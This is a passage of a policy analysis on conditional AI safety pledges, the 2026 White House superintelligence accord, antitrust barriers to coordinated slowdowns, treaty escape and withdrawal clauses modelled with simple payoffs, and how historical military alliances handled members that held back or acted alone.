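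The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it believes each level of capability calls for from those it plans to adopt itself, reasoning that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks fit, according to the policy's version log (Anthropic, 2026). The log runs to version 3.3, from May 2026, and mentions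 no return to the old commitment.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each have a clause like OpenAI's, and each normally gives outsiders six weeks to test a dangerous model before release. A releases one after two weeks. B confirms this, announces that it is adjusting, and cuts its own testing to three weeks, which is still more protective than A's. C does the same. B and C can each argue that their own cut adds little risk, because attackers already have A's model. All three companies have now cut their testing by at least half, and B and C have broken no promise. If A later drops testing altogether, B and C can cut theirs to a few days.

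The requirement to stay more protective stops B and C from undercutting A, but it also ties their safeguards to those of the least careful company, which may never have signed anything. The process could start by mistake, since B cannot see all of A's safeguards and might judge them weaker than they are.

A clause may require a company to pause only if it is significantly ahead of all its rivals. If every company had such a clause, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading US companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Each company would decide for itself whether a few months is a "significant" lead.

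A company can also become more cautious before others do. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Other companies have no duty to wait. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its requirements when a rival is careless, but does not require it to match a rival's extra precautions.

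Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good safety practices spread even when companies are free not to adopt them. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt and appeal to researchers. It seems less likely to work for a six-week delay, and his only evidence is his own account.

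### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Even an unconditional pledge takes effect only once someone decides that its threshold has been met, and under these policies the company itself decides. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but an outsider trying to hold Anthropic to the threshold would still struggle to say when it was crossed.

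A company can also rewrite the pledge. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. It said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, which is a reasonable explanation. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic needed no one else's consent for either change, but it published both, so critics could see what had changed.

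### Why make a pledge conditional at all?

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It writes in its policy that if one careful company stopped while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that aspirational goals work better.

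Critics answer that the old pledge was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when it would be dangerous, and treats the change as a matter of trust. Anthropic could have made the 2023 promise conditional on its rivals' actions from the start. People who joined or supported the company because the promise was unconditional can reasonably trust its next one less. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's clause also drew criticism when it appeared, and the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment".

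The argument continued into October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed the new scaling policy among reasons to doubt Anthropic. He added that the company had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model.

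Anthropic's argument seems strong against a long pause by one company, which could easily let less careful rivals take the lead. It is weaker against a short pause. Anthropic has just accepted a six-week delay with competitors close behind, so it evidently thinks some unilateral restraint is tolerable. A company could commit unconditionally to pauses of that length and make only longer ones depend on what rivals do.

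### "Believe", "should" and "will"

The most prominent joint text by American AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord describes four layers of control: each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three.

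In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee that reviews foreign investment criticises the pact's wording. The signatories write that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. The official says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The pact uses "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

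The superintelligence accord that Trump called "morally binding" leaves each company a good deal of room in how and when it carries out the promised controls and audits. The Accord sets no deadline, and Business Standard notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. But the signatories also say of the controls and audits that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, so a company that never hired an outside auditor would have gone back on its word.

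Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could still punish companies that break their public pledges. If so, a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "believe" to "will", since a vague promise is harder to break.

Amodei had asked for much more two weeks earlier, in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on the pace of development, with government involvement. Third, the US would seek coordination with China. The second step could include checkpoints. If a model had a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own, it would have to pass agreed safety tests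 before development continued. This step could also limit the computation used in training or the use of AI to improve AI.

The Accord overlaps with the first step at most. An auditor who checks whether controls work has a narrower job than an evaluator who sits inside the company and reports incidents as they happen. Nothing in the four layers would delay a training run, and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Anthropic was able to commit to the first step on its own because letting evaluators in requires nothing from a competitor, but the second step requires an agreement.

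### Why the companies cannot simply sign a contract

American antitrust law makes an agreement to slow AI development risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. The firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to make an agreement lawful if its only purpose is to restrict production.

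The rule of reason might not help much either, because it weighs effects on competition, and public safety is a different kind of benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a ban on competitive bidding by engineers, which their professional society defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was the danger, and AI companies defending a joint slowdown would have to make a very similar one.

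In a 1940 case about oil companies that propped up petrol prices, the Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not give the companies immunity from antitrust law. The president's signature on the Accord therefore probably does not protect companies that go beyond it. According to Holland & Knight, an existing statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and suggests government mediation or antitrust waivers.

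Stronger contract terms could not keep companies in a joint slowdown. A contract that fined any member for leaving would be good evidence of an illegal agreement, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it. Customers could sue for three times their losses. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with one to invest jointly in safety research while "independently determining our development timelines". The second carries much less legal risk, but it leaves each company free to set its own timelines, which a pacing agreement is meant to settle.

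A company that decides alone to delay a model has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply to it. A public offer to delay if rivals do the same is less clearly outside Section 1, since a court might treat the rivals' acceptance as an agreement. This complicates efforts to have companies adopt clauses that make them slow down together, in place of clauses that let each one relax when a rival does.

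Legislation avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. Amodei's November essay proposes a US law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving AI, and measures to pace frontier development. Regulators could block internal training as well as commercial releases. Such a law would apply to Meta and xAI whether or not they had signed an agreement. It would not apply to a company that trains and sells its models only in China, so limiting those models would still require an agreement between governments.

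## Why would governments that want a binding agreement write a way out of it?

Exit clauses are common in binding treaties. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) finds withdrawal clauses in treaties on human rights, trade, the environment, arms control and intellectual property. These clauses seem to work against the governments that want them, because a government usually joins a binding treaty to bind the other members, and any way out it obtains for itself normally goes to them as well.

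Helfer argues that an exit clause has opposite effects before and after a treaty enters into force, and drafters have to write a single clause for both periods. Beforehand, it makes joining less risky, so more states join and they may accept heavier duties. Afterwards, it tempts members to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and a member that expects others to leave has less reason to spend money on complying.

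### Paying to suspend a duty

Suppose a government is considering the training pact from earlier, in which ten states agree not to permit large AI training runs without joint approval. Membership is worth 5 to it in a normal year, and staying out is worth 0. In a crisis year membership is worth −30, perhaps because a non-party has announced a powerful model and the government cannot respond. Each year has a 0.2 probability of crisis. An average year of membership is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so the government stays out, although the pact would have suited it in four years out of five.

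Suppose the agreement has an escape clause that lets a member suspend its duties for a year in a crisis if it pays a penalty p. The government then avoids the loss of 30, so membership is worth 4 − 0.2p in an average year, which is positive for any penalty below 20. But if suspending in a normal year would also save the government 3, it would suspend every year if the penalty were below 3. With a penalty between 3 and 20, the government would join and suspend only in a crisis. At a penalty of 10, for example, membership is worth an average of 2 a year.

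A penalty of 25 would fail less obviously. A member in a crisis would use the clause, since 25 is less than 30, but a government that foresaw this would not have joined. If the penalty were above 30, no member would ever use the clause.

If a government must pay a penalty to suspend its duties, nobody has to check whether its crisis is real. With a penalty of 10, a government would suspend only if it expected to gain more than 10, and in a normal year it would gain only 3. The penalty therefore partly makes up for the lack of outside review under a self-judging clause. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers a similar problem in trade, where each government knows how much political pressure it is under and the others do not.

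The example simplifies a model from Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In the model, two identical governments agree on a penalty and then set their tariffs each period, without knowing how hard their industries will press for protection in future. A government keeps its tariffs low under mild pressure. Under stronger pressure, it pays the penalty, raises its tariffs for one period and then returns to the agreement. If the penalty is too high, strong enough pressure makes it abandon the agreement for good. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, when governments face this uncertainty, some agreement with an escape clause is at least as good for both of them as an agreement without one.

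No one forces a government that suspends its obligations to compensate its partners. It does so to keep them cooperating, and they tolerate the suspension because they may need one themselves. The treaty's institution only has to verify the compensation and report it. In trade, a government typically compensates its partners by lowering some other tariff or by accepting equivalent barriers from them. In a pact limiting AI training, the closest equivalent might be a cut in the suspending member's permitted computation in later years.

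Governments seem to use such clauses less often when they have to give up more to do so. According to Rosendorff and Milner, governments invoked the escape clause in the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but used its antidumping rules, which required less of them, more than 2,000 times after 1970.

So far the example counts only the member that suspends its duties. If all ten members have the same clause and their crises are independent, an average of two will suspend their duties each year, and all ten will keep to the cap in only about 11% of years. That may be tolerable for tariffs, but a training cap with two members missing might achieve very little. The crises would probably not be independent, since a powerful model from a non-party would alarm all ten members at once. Rosendorff and Milner also assume independent shocks and say that correlated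 ones would not change their central result, but they are modelling tariffs, which governments can lower again after a bad year.

An escape clause may also make the original negotiation easier. The political scientist James Fearon argued that states bargain harder over an agreement when they expect it to last, because its terms will bind them for longer. An escape clause makes those terms less permanent. Barbara Koremenos, whose argument Rosendorff and Milner summarise, makes a similar case for treaties of limited duration. A state that dislikes its share can try to improve it at the next renegotiation, and it still has a reason to comply until then because it wants further cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner think that renegotiating a whole agreement is harder and succeeds less often than using an escape clause. The difference may be smaller for AI agreements, because members would have to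 revisit a cap every few years anyway as training methods improve.

Arms control treaties rarely contain escape clauses, although many allow withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that this is because governments face fewer domestic surprises in arms control. Interest groups are less involved than in trade, and the military often takes part in the negotiations. If that is right, an AI treaty probably needs an escape clause, since large companies would press their governments for relief much as manufacturers do over trade. But a simpler explanation may be that a year of unrestricted weapons building does more lasting damage than a year of high tariffs. That explanation would count against an escape clause for AI.

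### More members or deeper commitments?

A treaty's depth is how far it makes members depart from what they would have done without it. Helfer thinks an easy exit can encourage states to accept deeper commitments, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, give a reason to doubt that depth is so easy to achieve. They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly comply with treaties despite weak enforcement, and had concluded that punishment matters little.

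Downs and colleagues describe a school board member who hears about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse far less, as in a rival district that has not cut its support for music. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States may likewise keep to their treaties because they choose ones that ask for little. SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement between the US and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%.

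Their own model has two states that would each set tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed tariff cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5% cut holds if each state would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. A deeper cut needs a longer punishment, and even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

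Whether a withdrawal clause makes an agreement shallower depends on how the members punish violations. In the tariff model, they punish by ending their own cooperation, which they can do as easily to a state that has left as to one that has cheated. A treaty that relies on its own fines or sanctions cannot apply them to a state that has properly withdrawn, so easy exit probably makes that kind of treaty somewhat shallower.

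Members are also less tempted to leave a treaty if they would lose its benefits. Helfer explains that a state that quits a free trade agreement loses access to the other members' markets, so even a very permissive exit clause will tempt few members. A state that quits a climate treaty, however, still benefits when the others cut their emissions.

Suppose that each of ten states loses 5 by restraining itself, and that each state's restraint is worth 2 to every one of the ten, including itself. If all ten take part, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. But a state that leaves while the other nine continue gets 9 × 2 = 18, so it leaves. The same reasoning applies to each remaining state in turn until only three are left. They get just 1 each, but they stay, because if one more left, the last two would each lose 5 and gain only 4, so they would stop restraining themselves too.

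If each state's restraint is worth only 0.6 to every state, including itself, states benefit from restraint only when at least nine take part. The agreement therefore ends if any of the nine leaves. Participation is nearly complete, but each member gains only 0.4, because large memberships are easiest to hold together when there is little to gain.

Agreements of this kind have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett studied such agreements, and in a 1994 paper that Downs and colleagues quote, he argued that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging chemicals, "may not have increased global net benefits substantially" compared with what countries would have done anyway. Most of the emissions cuts came before states ratified it.

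Drafters can try to reduce the incentive to leave. Helfer describes treaties that enter into force only once enough states have joined, and clauses that end a treaty if its membership falls below a set number. In the example where restraint is worth 2, a rule ending the pact as soon as anyone left would keep all ten states in, because a state that left would drop from 15 to 0. But the remaining nine could still get 13 each by continuing without it, and a state that expects them to will leave anyway.

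Another approach is to start with a few committed states, agree on something demanding, and admit others later. A strict exit clause helps at the start because it discourages states that are not serious about complying. For AI, this approach would suit a group that already included the leading developers, because if one of them stayed out, the group could accept strict commitments and still not control the technology.

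A training cap would be somewhere between a trade agreement and a climate treaty. Everyone benefits if fewer dangerous models exist, including states that haven't joined. But members could keep some benefits to themselves, such as access to each other's chips or safety research, and a state that left would lose these. The remaining members would also have a stronger reason than the nine in the example to stop cooperating when a state leaves, because a rival that trains above the cap while they stay under it may overtake them.

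### Why leaving with notice brings no advantage

Suppose two states can either restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain it, each gets a benefit of 10 per period. If one races while the other is still restrained, the one racing gets 14 in that period. The other then starts racing too, and each gets 4 per period from then on.

Let d be the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one. Permanent restraint is worth 10/(1 − d), while racing first is worth 14 + 4d/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if d is at least 0.4. If the one-off gain is 60 instead of 14, d has to be at least 50/56, or about 0.89. A government facing an election or a war might well be less patient than that.

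Both calculations assume that the first state to race gets a one-period head start, which a notice period can remove. Suppose a state has to announce its withdrawal one period ahead and stay restrained until then, while the other state watches and prepares. The withdrawing state gets 10 during the notice period. After that both states race, and it gets 4 a period, 6 less than if it had stayed. It never gets the 14 or the 60, so it is better off staying even if it cares very little about the future.

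A notice period works only if the other state can check that the leaver stays restrained until the period ends, and can be ready to race by then. In a pact with more than two members, the others also need the right to respond. Lawful withdrawal is not a breach, as Helfer points out, so the remaining members have no right to stop complying in return and may have to give notice themselves. If they wait to do so until the first withdrawal takes effect, they will remain bound for a full notice period after the first state is free.

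Notice also does not prevent secret cheating. A state that wants the 60 can start a hidden training run instead of leaving openly. One reason Helfer gives for leaving openly is that the threat to leave can be a way of bargaining. The other members have until the notice expires to offer better terms, and the state can stay if they do. A member that thinks the cap is too tight for its hospitals or laboratories might get it changed this way, and a hidden training run would not help it do that.

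A state might also accept research or equipment that other members share under the treaty, then leave with it before its own duties become burdensome. Helfer notes that many investment treaties guard against this by barring withdrawal for ten years and continuing to protect existing investments after a state leaves. An AI treaty could similarly keep a former member bound by its duties over shared technology.

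### Does advanced AI break the theory?

These arguments assume that states can notice a defection in time, respond to it, and later return to roughly where they were before. All three assumptions may be wrong for advanced AI.

In the racing example, the state that races first gets 4 a period afterwards because its rival catches up and races too. If its head start lets it dominate the rival for good, it might instead get 14 in every later period, and then no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile. By contrast, restraint can still be worthwhile when the one-off gain from racing first is as large as 60, if both states are patient enough. Even a notice requirement fails if a state expects to win an open race. If it values open racing at 12 a period, it will give notice, wait and leave.

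It is unclear whether an AI lead would be that decisive. Amodei says leading US companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that rivals can catch up. However, AI that speeds up AI research could turn a short lead into a lasting one. A government that wrongly believes a lead would be decisive will still break out, so the theory can fail even if no lead is decisive.

The technology may also be dangerous to the state that races. If breaking out has a two-thirds chance of a gain of 60 and a one-third chance of a loss of 100 because the state loses control of the system, its expected value is about 7. Another period of restraint is worth 10, so the state is no longer tempted to break out. This depends on the government believing the warnings about loss of control, and some governments plainly don't.

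In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that rivals will sign and then cheat. They think states break legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, so the US would restrict itself while authoritarian states caught up or overtook it. They also think nuclear treaties were easier to monitor because weapons often needed scarce or bulky components. Inspectors checking an AI system would probably need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which states are very unlikely to grant.

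If a violator can race for two periods before its rival notices, the required weight on the next period rises from 0.4 to about 0.63 when the payoff from racing alone is 14, and from 0.89 to about 0.94 when the payoff is 60.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, replies that an agreement can work without trust or perfect verification if cheating is detectable and has consequences serious enough to make complying the sensible choice. Wagman, who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is restrained too. She proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as an unusual rise in computing use or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and slow or pause specified development steps when these appear.

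Partial detection can greatly reduce the incentive to race in the racing example. Suppose the gain from racing alone is 60, but there is an 80% chance that the rival spots the preparations and starts racing at the same time, which leaves the violator with 4. The violator's expected payoff in that period falls from 60 to about 15, and the required weight on the next period falls from 0.89 to about 0.46, a level that states with ordinary patience could meet.

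McBride and Thierer ask for too much if they think a treaty fails unless inspectors can see everything. They more reasonably ask where an 80% chance of detection would come from, and Wagman's warning signs do not settle that question. A large training run needs a great deal of equipment and electricity, so outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing one. They are much less likely to notice a better training method that lets a laboratory do the same work with a tenth of the computation. A cap on large runs is therefore easier to defend against this objection than a general promise to slow down. McBride and Thierer's claim that states cheat under pressure is too sweeping, and the record of past treaties is a better guide.

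Irreversible gains cause the most trouble for escape clauses. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government that has accepted its penalty returns to the same game as before, but a government that trains an AI model during a suspension keeps it. If that AI model gave the government a further advantage worth 22 in later years, suspending in a normal year would gain it 25, so the penalty would have to exceed 25 to prevent abuse. The government would also accept a larger penalty in a crisis, so the upper limit would rise from 20 to 42.

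A workable penalty still exists, but the members have to set it before they know what the model will be worth. If they choose 30 and the lasting advantage turns out to be 40, members will suspend their duties in normal years and pay the penalty. If the advantage turns out to be only 5, the penalty is above the upper limit of 25, and a government that foresaw this would not have joined. The members could avoid guessing by requiring a returning member to delete whatever it trained during the suspension, but the others would need to be confident that it had kept no copy.

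## How have military alliances dealt with members that hold back or act alone?

Allies often disagree about what their treaty requires of them. Simple models of treaties leave this out by assuming that each member knows its obligations and decides only whether to meet them. An alliance therefore also has to settle who decides what the obligations are. Some have left that decision to a majority, some to the strongest member, and some to each member for itself.

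### Majority votes and sieges in classical Greece

In 421 BC Sparta made peace with Athens after ten years of war, and its ally Corinth refused to take part. The Greek historian Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), reports that Sparta sent envoys to complain. The envoys said the allies had agreed that a majority decision would bind everyone "unless the gods or heroes stood in the way". Corinth replied that the gods did stand in the way, because it had sworn oaths to cities in Thrace that had rebelled against Athens, and it could not honestly abandon them.

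Thucydides calls this a pretext. Corinth had other grievances that it preferred not to mention, including that it had not recovered the towns of Sollium and Anactorium from Athens. Corinth had created the obstacle itself by swearing the oaths, and the exception worked much like a self-judging clause because Corinth decided for itself that the obstacle existed.

Historians usually treat the majority rule as a standing rule of the Peloponnesian League, the modern name for Sparta and its allies. Lendon (1994), in *Thucydides and the 'Constitution' of the Peloponnesian League*, argues that the allies adopted it for this one war, probably in 432 BC, to stop any of them from making a separate peace. He thinks they also promised that each ally would end the war with at least the territory it had at the start. If so, Corinth could have made a stronger argument than it did, because the peace left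 it without two of its towns. Lendon also describes an arrangement from 382 BC under which a city could send money instead of troops to a campaign, and Sparta could fine any city that failed to send its share.

Athens led a rival alliance, the Delian League, and did not let members leave. When the island of Naxos left in about 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides says this was the first of several such cases, and that most defections began with members falling behind on the ships or tribute they owed. Many had chosen to pay money so that their citizens would not have to serve. Their payments built up the Athenian fleet, and when they later wanted to leave, they had no fleet of their own. A state that moved its largest computing centres onto another member's territory under an AI agreement could similarly lose its freedom to leave. Athens held the league together by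 force until it lost a large part of its fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, and members began to revolt the following year.

### Italy stays out in 1914

The Triple Alliance of 1882 required Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy to fight for one another only under certain conditions. If France attacked Italy "without direct provocation on her part", the other two had to help "with all their forces", according to the text in German History in Documents and Images. Italy had the same duty to Germany. If two or more outside great powers attacked a member that had not provoked them, all three had to fight.

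In the summer of 1914 Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, and Germany then declared war on Russia and France. Italy stayed neutral. As Haskew explains, it reasoned that the alliance was defensive and its partners had taken the offensive. It also complained that Austria-Hungary had moved against Serbia without first reaching an agreement with Italy. A later version of the treaty required such an agreement before either country changed the balance in the Balkans. Both arguments had a good basis in the text. Austria-Hungary could answer that the assassination of its heir in Sarajevo was a provocation, but nobody had authority under the treaty to rule on the dispute, so Italy made its own decision.

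Italy's motives look less respectable. In 1902 it had agreed with France that each would stay neutral if another country attacked the other, so, like Corinth, it had made a second promise that conflicted with the first. In May 1915 it renounced the alliance and went to war with Austria-Hungary, encouraged by the prospect of gaining territory. Even so, the treaty's conditions probably mattered, because Italy would have had a much weaker case for staying neutral if France had attacked Germany first.

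### "Such action as it deems necessary"

The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which created NATO, has a simpler condition for giving help and a looser duty to give it. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on them all. Each of the others "will assist" the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Every member must therefore help, but each can choose how it does so.

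A member's choice of response has some limits, because the action must aim to restore and maintain the security of the North Atlantic area. A government that answered an invasion of Norway with a diplomatic note would struggle to claim it had acted in good faith, though one that sent ammunition but no soldiers could probably do so.

Article 5 of NATO's treaty does not make clear who decides whether an armed attack has taken place. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reads the words "they agree that" as calling for a vote of all the members. The words could equally well record what the parties promised in 1949, in which case each member judges for itself. The members did decide together after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and their help included surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies. But an ally in need may also prefer to act alone, and the US fought its first campaign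 in Afghanistan largely outside NATO's command.

The US Senate was the main reason for the loose wording. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and leading senators would not accept a treaty that appeared to commit the country to war automatically. European governments wanted something closer to their own Brussels Treaty of 1948, whose members promised an ally under attack "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The compromise mentioned armed force but left each member to decide whether it was necessary. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty according to their "constitutional processes", which protected Congress's vote on going to war.

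The US Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949 by 82 votes to 13. It had twice failed to approve the covenant of the League of Nations, in 1919 and 1920, partly because Article 10 seemed to commit the US to defending other members' territory. Nobody can know how the Senate would have voted on a stricter treaty, but the earlier defeats make it plausible that the loose wording persuaded the Senate to approve this one.

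NATO's members made up for the treaty's loose promise by stationing troops where they would have to fight. American troops in West Germany would have been fighting from the first day of a Soviet invasion, whatever the US government later deemed necessary. A joint command also planned what each country's forces would do.

### Leaving the command, and staying out of a war

Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave one year after giving notice, but only from 1969, when the treaty had been in force for 20 years. France wanted more independence before then. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told the US that France would withdraw its forces from NATO's joint command, and he required foreign troops and NATO's headquarters to leave France by April 1967. France stayed in the treaty, so it and its allies still owed each other help under Article 5.

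France did not need an opt-out clause to leave NATO's joint command, because the members had built up the command through later decisions, outside the text of the treaty. If the treaty itself had established the command, France would have faced the rule, later written into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that a state normally leaves a whole treaty or none of it.

After France left NATO's military command in 1966, the other members moved the headquarters to Belgium and planned their joint defence in a committee without France. French and NATO commanders agreed the next year on how they might fight together in a war. Greece left the command in 1974, after Turkey invaded Cyprus, and rejoined in 1980. France returned in 2009 but stayed out of the group that discusses nuclear weapons policy. Neither departure led to widespread withdrawals.

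NATO's members have also stayed out of particular operations. NATO decides by consensus, and in March 2011 all 28 members let it take over the air and sea campaign in Libya. Germany, which had just abstained on the UN resolution authorising force, did not block the decision. But it took its ships in the Mediterranean out of NATO command and withdrew its crews from surveillance aircraft that might take part. In June the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that fewer than half the members were taking part and fewer than a third were willing to carry out strikes.

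Members' freedom to stay out of the fighting probably made the decision easier to reach, because a doubtful government did not have to choose between fighting and using its veto. (The EU has a formal procedure for standing aside in this way, called constructive abstention.) But this freedom also left a few members with most of the burden, and they nearly ran out of weapons against a fairly weak opponent.

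### The Rio Treaty's single exception

Under the Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance of 1947, or Rio Treaty, the US and the Latin American states agreed to treat an attack on one American state as an attack on all, as in NATO. Each member may decide for itself what immediate help to give until the members meet. They then decide together by a two-thirds vote, and can call for breaking off diplomatic relations with the aggressor, cutting trade and communications, or using armed force. Article 20 makes these decisions binding on all members, except that no state has to use force without its consent, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inter‐American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance*.

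With 21 members, a vote of 14 could therefore oblige the other seven to stop trading with a neighbour, but no majority could make a member send troops, so the opt-out covered only the most dangerous duty. In one respect this binds members more than Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty does, since NATO members cannot outvote an ally on anything.

The members applied the rule to Cuba in July 1964, when they voted 15 to 4 to cut diplomatic relations and most trade because Cuba had sent arms to rebels in Venezuela. Bolivia, Chile and Uruguay voted against the measures but obeyed within weeks, so the binding rule changed what they did. Mexico also voted against them, but it refused to comply and kept its embassy in Havana and its air link with the city. This openly breached the treaty, which did not allow members to refuse economic or diplomatic measures, but Mexico suffered no serious penalty.

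The same voting rule then made the sanctions hard to end. In November 1974, 12 members voted to lift them, three voted against and six abstained. That was two votes short of two-thirds, so the sanctions stayed in force. Several members had already restored relations with Cuba on their own, and in 1975 the members agreed that each could decide its own relations with Cuba. An AI agreement that required a two-thirds vote both to tighten a limit and to relax it could run into the same difficulty.

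### What a refusal can cost

New Zealand faced heavier consequences for a smaller refusal. Under ANZUS, its 1951 treaty with Australia and the US, each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". The treaty did not commit members to receiving warships. In 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange that wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. US policy was not to say which of its ships carried them. In early 1985 New Zealand turned away a destroyer, the USS Buchanan, because it could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons.

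After New Zealand barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, the US cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty. It did not impose trade sanctions, and Australia kept its own defence ties with both countries. New Zealand wrote the ban into law in 1987, and no American warship visited again until November 2016.

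France expelled a headquarters and kept its security guarantee, while New Zealand lost its guarantee after refusing a port visit. The treaty texts do not explain the difference. France had its own nuclear weapons and would have been behind the front line in a war with the Soviet Union, so its allies badly needed it. The US could defend the Pacific without New Zealand's ports, and it worried that governments in places it needed more, such as Japan, might copy the ban. The consequences of refusing seem to depend largely on how much the strongest member needs the country that refuses and how much it fears that others will follow.

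Allies can also punish a member that acts alone. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt to take back the Suez Canal and kept their plans from the US. Although the North Atlantic Treaty did not require them to ask permission, the Eisenhower administration withheld support for the pound, which was under heavy pressure, until Britain agreed to withdraw.

A member that holds back from one ally's war may reassure the others, although leaders often fear that disloyalty to one ally will alarm them all. Henry (2020), in *What Allies Want*, doubts that allies want loyalty in every situation. He finds that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when China threatened islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, allies wanted no risk that the US would abandon them or drag them into a war they did not want (entrapment). Research on the Vietnam War reviewed by ISSF similarly finds that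 allies often opposed American interventions because they feared that a costly war would leave the US unable to defend them. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries in 2025 and found that they feared entrapment as much as abandonment.

### How often do allies keep their promises?

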